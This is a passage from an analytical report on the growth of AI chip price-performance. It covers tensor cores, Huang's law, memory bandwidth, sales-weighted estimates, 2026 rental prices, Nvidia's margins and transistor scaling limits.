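Fitting a line makes the effect larger still, because the line runs from a low group of early points to a high group of late ones and is therefore steeper than the end-to-end growth. If chips are spread evenly over T years and a jump by a factor S happens halfway through, the jump adds 1.5 × ln S ÷ T to the slope of the fitted line. With S = 10 and T = 18 years, the jump adds 0.19. Subtracting this from 0.34, the slope for 40.8% annual growth, leaves 0.15, or about 16% a year.

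These bounds are rough because real chips are not spread evenly and the gain did not arrive all at once. If Nvidia charged extra for tensor cores, the jump in performance per dollar was smaller than tenfold, and the rest of the growth was faster than 16% to 24%.

The FP32 series also has a jump, because the MIT researchers count TF32 as FP32 from 2020. TF32 is an Nvidia format that runs on tensor cores and, despite its name, uses only 19 bits. On the H100 it is about 7 times as fast as true FP32. The MIT rate of 31% therefore mixes two formats, and its agreement with Epoch AI's 33% is partly luck. The Our World in Data chart avoids this problem by using FP32 throughout, but it leaves out the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in modern training.

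### Growth since the V100

Starting the trend with the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, avoids most of the jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit one trend to the whole period and don't give a separate rate for the years since the V100. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, allows a rough estimate because it shows how many Nvidia GPUs of each generation a theoretical $1 billion data centre would contain. The report also gives each data centre's total speed, but the totals use different number formats, so the last column below recalculates them using each chip's dense FP16 speed.

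| Generation | GPUs for $1 billion | BOND's total (exaFLOP/s) | Dense FP16 total (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal (P100), 2016 | 46,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Volta (V100), 2018 | 43,000 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Ampere (A100), 2020 | 28,000 | 17 | 8.7 |
| Hopper (H100), 2022 | 16,000 | 63 | 15.8 |
| Blackwell (B200), 2024 | 11,000 | 220 | 24.8 |

FP16 speed per dollar rose about sixfold from Pascal to Volta, then by another factor of 4.6 over the next three generations. It grew 29% a year from 2018 to 2024, but starting one generation earlier, with Pascal, would give 52%. Epoch AI also starts from Pascal and finds that the GB300 of 2025 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its 2016 launch price, or about 49% growth a year after inflation. That figure mostly reflects the arrival of tensor cores.

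I would treat the 29% as approximate because the data centre is theoretical, the GPU counts are rounded, and BOND's years don't always match the year a chip first shipped. For example, the V100 came out in 2017, and moving the first point back a year to match would lower the rate to 24%. If the $1 billion is in each year's dollars, adjusting for inflation would raise 29% to about 34%. But these figures include the whole data centre, so they are closer than chip prices to what a developer pays.

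The MIT data allow a partial check on whether FP16 price-performance is still growing at 41% a year on list prices. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, the best value is a Blackwell-generation chip, at 0.05 teraFLOPS per dollar at FP16. The H100 gives 0.033 at a price of $30,000. That is a gain of about 50% in two or three years, or 15% to 23% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but these figures don't suggest that growth is still as fast as 41%.

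Some of the gains since 2018 were also one-off. Tensor cores were 8 times as fast as FP32 circuits on the V100 and 15 times as fast on the H100, as Nvidia devoted more of its designs to matrix arithmetic. In the introduction to its hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year and counted gains from tensor cores and shorter formats separately. Without such design changes, the underlying rate is probably below 29%.

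### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a claim of much faster progress, but it concerns the speed of AI chips, not their price. In the version that Epoch AI tested in 2022, GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, or 90% faster each year. Epoch AI found that this greatly overstated the long-run trend, since speed across the 470 GPUs in its dataset had grown 35% a year.

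Huang made a stronger claim in 2024, of a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace it to the P100's 19 teraFLOPS in 2016 and the B200's 20,000 in 2024, which implies growth of 138% a year. But the P100 figure is for FP16, while the B200 figure is for FP4 with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another two. The remaining factor of about 130 is the gain in dense FP16 speed, which comes partly from the introduction of tensor cores and a second die.

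BOND's totals mix number formats in the same way. They grow 44-fold between Volta and Blackwell, but only 4.6-fold when the same data centres are all measured at dense FP16.

The MIT researchers object that Huang's law relies on five GPUs. They also consider combining number formats questionable for describing past progress and plainly wrong for predicting future progress, because the number of bits can't keep falling. The historical part of this objection is weaker than the rest. If a model works just as well at FP8 as at FP16, its owner gets twice as much computing for the money, and a measure that ignores this understates the gain. But whether it works as well depends on the task, and can't be determined from a chip's specification sheet.

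Del Sozzo and colleagues' own FP16 series also starts with 32-bit speeds, which they acknowledge might look like the same mistake. They argue that the older chips had to do 16-bit work with 32-bit circuits, so users got the 32-bit speed. That is a fair account of the past, and the series has one format change instead of several. They don't offer the 40.8% as a forecast, and they doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, since many of the improvements came from short-term measures such as lower precision and joining several pieces of silicon.

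### When memory is the limit

Every rate so far measures arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, and if it can't fetch them fast enough, its arithmetic circuits wait. For a job that needs a certain number of operations and has to move a certain number of bytes, the time is at least the larger of these two:

arithmetic time = operations ÷ peak FLOP/s

memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

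A language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 60 gigabytes when stored on one H100 at FP16, which uses two bytes per parameter. To produce one token, a short piece of text, for one user, the chip reads every parameter once and does one multiplication and one addition with it. Reading 60 gigabytes at the H100's 3.3 terabytes a second takes about 18 milliseconds. Doing the 60 billion operations at 990 teraFLOPS takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. A new chip with the same price and memory but twice the peak FLOP/s would double the measured price-performance but produce this user's tokens barely any faster.

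Serving many users together helps a lot, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this example, arithmetic and memory take equal time at about 300 users. Training also reuses each parameter many times, so arithmetic is more often the limit there. Real workloads fall somewhere between the extremes. The next table shows what the MIT growth rates per dollar would mean after ten years for three kinds of job:

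| Type of job | Gain per dollar after ten years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by FP16 arithmetic | 31-fold | 41% |
| Half its time on each at the start | 4.0-fold | 15% |
| Limited by memory bandwidth | 2.1-fold | 8% |

The middle job alternates between arithmetic and memory access, so their times add up. After ten years, the arithmetic half of its cost has fallen to 1.6% of the original total (0.5 ÷ 31) and the memory half to 24% (0.5 ÷ 2.1). Memory then accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, and cheaper arithmetic can't reduce the memory half.

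Bandwidth per dollar has grown so slowly because GPU prices have risen. In the MIT data, bandwidth per GPU grew 23% a year, but price per GPU grew 15%. The high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia began using in 2016 is much faster than the older graphics memory, but also more expensive. Epoch AI's data on machine-learning chips also show slow growth in memory, with capacity and bandwidth each doubling about every four years while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years.

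The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth will probably widen more slowly from here than the table suggests. The P100 could do about 26 FP16 operations in the time it took to read one byte, and the H100 can do 300. The fastest chips in the MIT dataset combine 2,250 teraFLOPS with 7.7 terabytes a second, or about 290 operations per byte. Most of the increase came with tensor cores, and the ratio has hardly changed since 2022. Shorter number formats also ease the memory limit, because a parameter stored in 8 bits takes half as long to read as one stored in 16. Even so, a forecast for running models should not assume that chips reach their FP16 rate without checking how often memory limits them.

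## What buyers have paid since 2023

A trend in launch prices counts every chip equally, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI weighted chips by sales and estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to late 2025. At launch prices, performance per dollar has grown about 30% a year since 2018. Much of the difference comes from the choice of dates and from a boost to 4-bit arithmetic in one chip. But in 2026 memory became more expensive, and most GPUs cost more to rent in October than in January.

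### How the sales-weighted estimate works

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

This is the same as averaging the chips' performance per dollar, using each chip's share of spending as its weight.

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100's performance is the same at 16 bits as at 8, about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. Using shorter numbers does not by itself raise performance on this measure, so the estimate avoids the main fault of Huang's law.

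The data cover 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon. The next table averages Epoch AI's figures for individual chips by quarter, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
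| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

An exponential trend fitted to all twelve quarters shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI estimates that growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. After that, performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

US export rules are part of the reason performance per dollar grew so little in this period. Nvidia sold a weakened chip in China, the H20, which gave less than a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. By mid-2024 the H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending. Without it, performance per dollar would have grown about 12% a year up to that point.

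The prices are less certain than the formula. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* checks the result against Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs. If the Blackwell figure is too low because the estimated price is too high, performance per dollar grew somewhat faster than 49%.

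### One product cycle is too short for a trend

Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The jump to Blackwell makes the fitted line steeper, as tensor cores did in the longer record of launch prices.

Estimates of how fast performance per dollar grew vary widely, even between quarters at similar stages of a product's life. Hopper took 48% of spending in the first quarter of 2023, and Blackwell took 47% in the first quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar grew 32% a year between those two quarters. It grew 61% a year between the fourth quarter of 2023, when Hopper took 86% of spending, and the fourth quarter of 2025, when Blackwell took 79%. The data cover less than three years and only one change of generation, which is too little to tell which rate is typical.

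Based on Epoch AI's figures, the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020, scores about 0.64, and the GB300 of 2025 scores 2.33. That is growth of about 29% a year, well below 49%. But the 29% depends on an assumption about the GB300's speed and another about the A100's price.

### The GB300's advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic

Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72. The GB200 rack came first, and the GB300 rack followed in 2025 with an updated GPU. Nvidia's specifications list the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for both racks. Only the 4-bit speed rose, from 720 to 1,080 petaFLOPS (thousands of teraFLOPS) without sparsity. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a product page from a semiconductor research firm, attributes the GB300's improvement to 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

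Epoch AI's scores of 1.76 for the GB200 and 2.33 for the GB300 therefore use the 4-bit figure. The GB200 scores the same at 8 bits, because halving the number of bits exactly doubles its speed. The GB300's 4-bit score is 1.5 times its 8-bit score of about 1.55, so at 8 bits it is slightly worse value than the GB200. GB300 buyers were also paying for 50% more memory, which the score does not include.

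Rescoring the GB300 at 8 bits in every quarter lowers the fitted trend from 49% to about 40% a year, and growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 31%. A developer whose models run well at 4 bits gets the extra speed, but Nvidia achieved it by favouring one number format, which will be hard to repeat.

The A100's price matters just as much. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000, which is what buyers paid in 2022 and 2023, when the chip was two or three years old. At launch in 2020, Nvidia listed an eight-GPU A100 server at $199,000, or $25,000 per GPU. If the rest of the server added 38% to the price of the GPUs, as one cost breakdown of an H100 server suggests, the GPU alone cost about $18,000. After adjusting that for inflation, growth from the A100 to the GB300 could be any of these:

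| Price used for the A100 | GB300 at 4 bits | GB300 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 price, about $12,000 | 29% a year | 19% a year |
| 2020 list price, about $18,000 | 45% a year | 34% a year |

The 8-bit column is the better guide to a rate that could last. Its lower figure is probably too low because it compares an ageing A100 with a new GB300. Its upper figure is probably too high because large buyers in 2020 would have got a discount on the list price. A rate between 25% and 30% seems most likely, which agrees with the growth in launch prices since the V100.

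### Chips at cost and chips at market price

Epoch AI uses the price that a chip's main owner pays. For Nvidia's customers, that price includes Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and pay only their manufacturing partners, so their chips look cheaper than they would on the open market.

The difference in margins explains about two-thirds of the lead that Google's TPU v6e has over Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI estimates that the v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays its partner Broadcom about $4,100 for it. At that price it scores 5.88, compared with 2.33 for the GB300. If Google sold it at a gross margin of 75%, about what Nvidia earns, it would cost around $7,000 and score about 3.4.

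Mixing the two kinds of price has little effect on the growth rate, though. A trend fitted only to the five Nvidia products that Epoch AI lists separately gives growth of 48% a year, almost the same as the full sample. Nvidia's chips make up most of the spending, so they largely determine both trends.

Google's TPUs, which it buys near cost, also give a rough check on technical progress without Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $3,400 for each TPU v4, which it offered to cloud customers from May 2022, and pays about $12,000 for each TPU v7, available since November 2025. Google's published speeds are 275 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for the v4 and 4,614 at 8 bits for the v7, an 8.4-fold gain when speed is multiplied by bit width. By that measure, performance per dollar grew 28% a year before adjusting for inflation. Growth was uneven, and the v6e of 2024 offers more arithmetic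 per dollar than the newer v7.

Nvidia's manufacturing costs suggest slower progress, though the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a range of $5,700 to $7,300 for the standalone version of the Blackwell GPU. For the H100, the investment bank Raymond James estimated about $3,300 in 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated $5,300, but the lower figure fits better with memory prices. At the $10 to $20 a gigabyte that Epoch AI gives, the H100's 80 gigabytes cost at most $1,600. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits, so if the B200 costs $6,400 and the H100 $3,300, arithmetic per dollar of manufacturing cost rose only about 1.2-fold in two years, or 8% a year. The low and high ends of the B200 range give 15% and 1% a year. The comparison ignores the B200's larger memory, which is 2.4 times the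 H100's, and covers only one step between generations, before memory prices jumped.

### Rents, memory and wafers in 2025 and 2026

Hourly rents show what has happened to prices since Epoch AI's series ended. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall a long way as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers each month and checks their answers against actual deals.

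At one-third utilisation, an H100 rented at $1.70 an hour gives 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the same as the earlier estimate for an owned H100 with its server and network. Five months later the price was $2.35, which gives 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 28% less.

Rents were higher still by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual transactions in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Advertised rates also rose, though they can be a poor guide to what large customers pay. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud service raised its rate for reserved blocks of H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October.

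Other rental data also show prices rising in 2026, but by different amounts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the AI industry, published figures from Ornn Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that these figures show rents since January up 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report citing the same source, gives 143% and 54%. It also describes H100 rents falling to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis saw contract prices climbing fast. Prices for short-term rentals and one-year contracts may have moved differently, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on a single index.

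Newer chips account for most of the increase in advertised rents. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks median posted rents for three groups of GPUs. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for those from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for GPUs released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips in the newest group changed a lot as Blackwell chips came onto the market, so the rise in its median partly reflects better chips.

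Servers have become more expensive too. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price of a new eight-GPU H100 server at $40,555 per GPU in 2026, compared with about $35,000 in the listings Epoch AI collected earlier. A refurbished server costs only 24% less than a new one. A server with the B300, the latest Blackwell GPU, costs $68,035 per GPU. At those prices, the B300 gives only about a third more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than a new H100, though the H100 design is almost three years older.

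Memory is the main reason chips now cost more to make. In the first quarter of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two types of ordinary computer memory were heading for about four times (LPDDR5) and five times (DDR5) their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. The price of the memory packaged with AI chips rose much less. IntuitionLabs, citing the market researcher TrendForce, reports increases of nearly 20% for 2026 deliveries of HBM3E, the type that Blackwell uses.

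HBM3E still has a large effect on the cost of AI chips because they contain so much of it. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. At the 63% share, a 20% increase in its price would raise the average component cost by about 13%.

The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, make up 13% to 14% of component spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them on silicon wafers, doesn't publish its wafer prices. But a 20% increase in the price of a finished wafer would add less than 3% to the cost of the components. Wafer prices still matter indirectly because memory makers also face rising factory costs.

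Nvidia has so far absorbed part of the increase. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the company is honouring prices it agreed before its costs rose. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027, and plans new prices for the following year. If higher costs explain the whole fall, a typical Nvidia product will cost about 13% more to make, relative to its price.

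These increases happened because demand grew faster than factories could expand, so they don't measure how fast chip technology is improving. There would be much less of that demand if AI improved only modestly, so a baseline shouldn't treat 2026 prices as the start of a lasting slowdown.

### What a fall in Nvidia's margin would do

A chip's price depends on what it costs to make and on the seller's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs:

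price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Out of every $100 in sales, $25.20 went on production and $74.80 was margin. If weak demand halved the margin, the outcome would depend on whether the dollars or the percentage halved:

| Change in margin | New price of a $100 product | Gain in price-performance |
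|---|---|---|
| Margin in dollars halves | $62.60 | 1.6-fold |
| Margin as a percentage halves | $40.30 | 2.5-fold |
| Margin falls to zero | $25.20 | 4.0-fold |

The first row uses the more natural meaning of a halved margin, which implies a 37% price fall. The last row shows the limit, because no company can sell below production cost for long.

The 74.8% margin covers all of Nvidia's business, and the margin on the GPUs alone seems to be higher. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's margin at more than 85% in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates about 80% for the B200. But Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs as part of larger systems, probably at lower margins, so the company-wide figure is reasonable to use.

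Buyers of complete data centres would gain less than the table suggests. In the earlier cost breakdown, the chip made up 45% of the total cost of a working H100. If the chip's price fell by 37% and other costs stayed the same, the total cost would fall by about 17%, and a dollar would buy 20% more computation. The gain would be larger if servers and networks also got cheaper.

A falling margin speeds up price-performance growth only while it is falling. If manufacturing cost per operation fell fast enough to raise price-performance by 25% a year, and the margin in dollars halved over two years, price-performance would grow 58% a year during those two years and 25% a year afterwards. The average would be 31% a year over ten years and 28% over twenty. A forecaster who expects AI spending to level off after 2028 should therefore add a one-time increase in price-performance and keep the long-run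 growth rate unchanged.

### After the cryptocurrency downturns

Demand for Nvidia's graphics cards has weakened twice before. In 2017 and 2021, people bought large numbers of them to earn cryptocurrency by "mining", which means doing calculations that keep the currency's records secure. Shops and resellers charged well above list price. Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018 and 2022, and the currency Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Both times, card prices fell back to around list price within months.

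Nvidia's gross margin also fell, but only briefly. Its accounts show a drop from about 60% to 55% in the quarter that ended in January 2019, and from about 65% to 44% in the quarter that ended in July 2022, when it wrote off unsold stock. The margin was back above 60% within about a year of each low.

Two new Nvidia cards offered slightly less FP32 speed per dollar of list price than their predecessors. The RTX 2080 launched in September 2018 at $699, compared with $599 for the GTX 1080 two years earlier, and delivered about 3% less speed per dollar. The RTX 4080 launched in November 2022 at $1,199, compared with $699 for the RTX 3080, and delivered about 5% less. Buyers got a bargain on existing cards, but the next generation brought no lasting gain by this measure, although the RTX 2080 did add tensor cores.

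An AI slump would probably lower prices more than the slumps in crypto mining did. Data centres now account for 93% of Nvidia's sales, while miners were never most of its customers. Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, with $203 billion due in its 2028 fiscal year. If demand fell before then, it might have to sell a great many chips at whatever price buyers would pay. Those chips could be very cheap for a year or two, but after the slumps of 2018 and 2022, prices for the next generation did not stay low.

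## Engineering estimates of the gains that remain

A price trend can't show when the improvements behind it will run out. In an appendix to her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra instead listed the gains she could foresee for silicon chips, which came to a 144-fold increase in computation per dollar over about 20 years, or 28% a year. Better chips account for a factor of 18, most of which buyers had probably received by 2025. Lower prices and longer use account for the remaining factor of eight. Physical limits on energy use leave room for much larger gains, but new manufacturing processes no longer make transistors much cheaper.

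### The five factors behind the 144-fold gain

The table shows Cotra's factors, as *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises them, and the yearly growth each would contribute if it arrived evenly. (Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks on which most current AI depends.)

| Source of the gain | Factor | Growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Better transistors | 3 | 5.6% |
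| Chip designs suited to deep learning | 6 | 9.4% |
| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 | 3.5% |
| Chips kept in use for longer | 2 | 3.5% |
| Scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 | 3.5% |
| All five | 144 | 28% |

Better transistors and better designs together give an 18-fold gain, which is only 16% a year. The rest of the 28% has to come from making the same performance cheaper.

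The factor of six for chip design combines a gain of about 3x from cheaper communication with one of 2x from replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, according to Cotra's reasoning, which Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Communication here means moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic circuits. Drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Cotra estimated that it makes up 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU.

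Reading a number from a chip's main memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading one bit from main memory and 0.15 picojoules for one FP16 operation. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. A chip with more of its memory next to the arithmetic circuits would read from main memory less often.

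A threefold saving from this looks optimistic. Cotra expected communication costs to fall to roughly the level of arithmetic costs. If communication starts at 75% of the total cost and falls to equal arithmetic, the total only halves. If it starts at 80%, the total falls by a factor of 2.5. Using 2 instead of 3 lowers the full product from 144 to 96 and annual growth from 28% to 26%.

The timing matters more, because Cotra expected the sixfold design gain to come once, within 5 to 10 years. If it took ten years and the other factors arrived evenly over twenty, computation per dollar would grow 40% a year in the first decade and 17% in the second. The 28% average over both decades would then be too high for the 2030s.

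Cotra called these hardware forecasts the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not read the industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

### How slower progress can lower prices

If a generation of chips stays on the market for four years instead of two, companies can spread its research and design costs over about twice as many chips, and competition should push the price down.

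Cutting research spending would not be enough to halve hardware prices, because research is now too small a share of the price. Nvidia spent about 26% of its revenue on research and development in fiscal 2020 but about 10% in fiscal 2025. Even if it stopped all research and passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by about a tenth. Suppliers have research costs too, but most of the price reduction would have to come from lower profit margins. When products change slowly, rivals have time to catch up, and the leader can't charge as much.

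Nvidia's gross margin was about 62% in fiscal 2020 and 74.8% in late 2026. A return to 62% at today's production costs would raise price-performance 1.5-fold. A fall in demand would also lower this margin, so adding the full gain to a forecast that already allows for an AI slump would count part of it twice.

Slower progress also lets owners keep chips for longer. A company replaces a working chip when a new one does the same work cheaply enough to justify the purchase. If price-performance grows 28% a year, a new chip offers 2.7 times as much speed per dollar after four years. At 10% a year, it offers only 1.5 times as much, so there is less reason to replace the old one.

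Doubling the H100's life from four years to eight would raise FLOP per dollar about 1.8-fold on the full costs given earlier, rather than twofold, because the chip would also use electricity in the extra years. Longer use would not change price-performance, however. Without the factor for longer use, Cotra's remaining factors multiply to 72, or growth of 24% a year.

Buyers have some evidence that old chips can stay useful. In late 2026, GPUs released before 2020 still rented for about $1 an hour. A shortage of newer chips helped keep that price up, so old chips may not earn money for as long when newer ones are easier to get.

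Cotra's last factor covers economies of scale, greater specialisation and closer optimisation, which would bring the cost of a chip nearer to the cost of the power it uses. Chipmakers have probably achieved some of these savings already, given how much AI chip production has grown since 2020. Most buyers haven't benefited, because margins rose and memory became scarce.

### Smaller transistors that cost almost as much

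A foundry manufactures chips for other companies to sell. Foundries name their processes in nanometres (nm), with a smaller number for each new generation. The figures below are published estimates, scaled so that the figure for the 12 nm process is 1. Nvidia's V100, the chip Cotra started from, used a 12 nm process.

| Process | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Power | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
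| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Transistors became about 1.9 times cheaper between 12 nm and 5 nm, but the step to 3 nm lowered their cost by only 4%. The columns are not fully consistent, because multiplying wafer price by area gives a relative cost of 0.37 at 3 nm instead of 0.50. By that calculation, the last step saves 21%, which is still modest for a full generation.

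TSMC's plans as of 2025 point to smaller steps from here:

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Gain in density | Power saved at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E (2023) | 15% | 25–30% |
| A16 | Late 2026 (planned) | N2P, a variant of N2 | 7–10% | 15–20% |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | 20% | 25–30% |

From N3E to A14, density would rise by 38% in five years, or about 7% a year, compared with 41% a year under Moore's law. Energy efficiency would improve faster than density, by 12% to 15% a year. That would let chip designers run more circuits within the same power limit, even if each transistor costs as much as before.

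Based on the density figures, each transistor costs more on N2 than on N3E if the N2 wafer costs over 15% more. Press reports in 2025 put the wafer price increase between 10% and 50%, so transistors on N2, the newest process, may well cost more.

The industry's long-range roadmap also projects limited shrinkage. Ho and colleagues report that it puts the spacing between transistor gates at 38 nm by 2037, down from 48 nm on the 3 nm process. If transistors shrank by that proportion in both directions, density would rise only 1.6-fold. Cotra's threefold gain therefore looks hard to reach without stacking transistors in layers.

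### A model in which GPUs stop getting faster

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when shrinking transistors would stop making GPUs faster. They fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

A core is one of the many small processing units in a GPU. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale, and the number of cores alone accounts for 94%. The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years, while process size halved every 4.8 years. With these trends, the formula gives speed growth of 34% a year, about four-fifths of it from extra cores. Smaller transistors help mainly by making room for those cores.

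The model then extends both trends until they reach a limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm, not much more than the width of a silicon atom, and will probably stop shrinking somewhere between that size and 3 nm. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each one. No GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million, so the model assumes that the minimum per core probably lies between these values.

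Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In the median run for leading GPUs, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and core counts stop rising in 2033. Overall, growth ends between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32. These limits are 1.5 to 15 times the speed of the H100, which reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2025.

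The dates depend heavily on process size, which is now closer to a brand name than a measurement. The gates on a 3 nm process are about 48 nm apart. Epoch AI acknowledges that the term seems "made-up" but found that it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors. Even so, process size is a poor guide to density. If the names of TSMC's processes were true widths, going from 3 nm to A14 (1.4 nm) would make transistors 4.6 times as dense, but TSMC expects them to be about 1.4 times as dense.

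The limit also leaves out most of the arithmetic in AI, because the model covers FP32 without tensor cores. With tensor cores, the B200 already performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP16. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that better memory and higher utilisation also improve performance. They left out 3D designs, and they note that once transistors stop shrinking, designers might learn to build cores from fewer of them. They also mention an estimate by the writer Veedrac that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works.

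Most importantly, the article forecasts speed rather than price. It converts its limits to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, but it appears to leave out the price, because 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years is about 10²² operations for the whole GPU. Dividing by the price of a $30,000 GPU running at full speed would give roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Even if speed stopped rising, competition and longer use could still make each operation cheaper for years.

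### Joining several pieces of silicon

The machines that print circuits can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, and the H100's die already covers 814. Nvidia gets past this limit by joining dies through advanced packaging, which places logic dies and stacks of memory on a shared base with very fine wiring.

Putting more silicon in each package makes each GPU faster but doesn't necessarily make computation cheaper. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, and is 2.3 times as fast at FP16, so its speed per transistor is about 13% lower. Some of the extra transistors serve other purposes, including FP4 arithmetic. TSMC plans packages in 2027 with more than nine times the area that a lithography machine can pattern in a single exposure, so speed per GPU could keep rising quickly while buyers pay for more silicon in each one.

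Packaging can reduce waste, because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At an assumed but plausible 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8 cm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 67% of 4 cm² dies. Using the smaller dies would cut the cost of working silicon by a third. But logic dies make up only 13% to 14% of component spending on AI chips, so this would save less than 5% of that spending. The saving would be smaller still in practice, because Nvidia can sell a large die with its faulty cores switched off.

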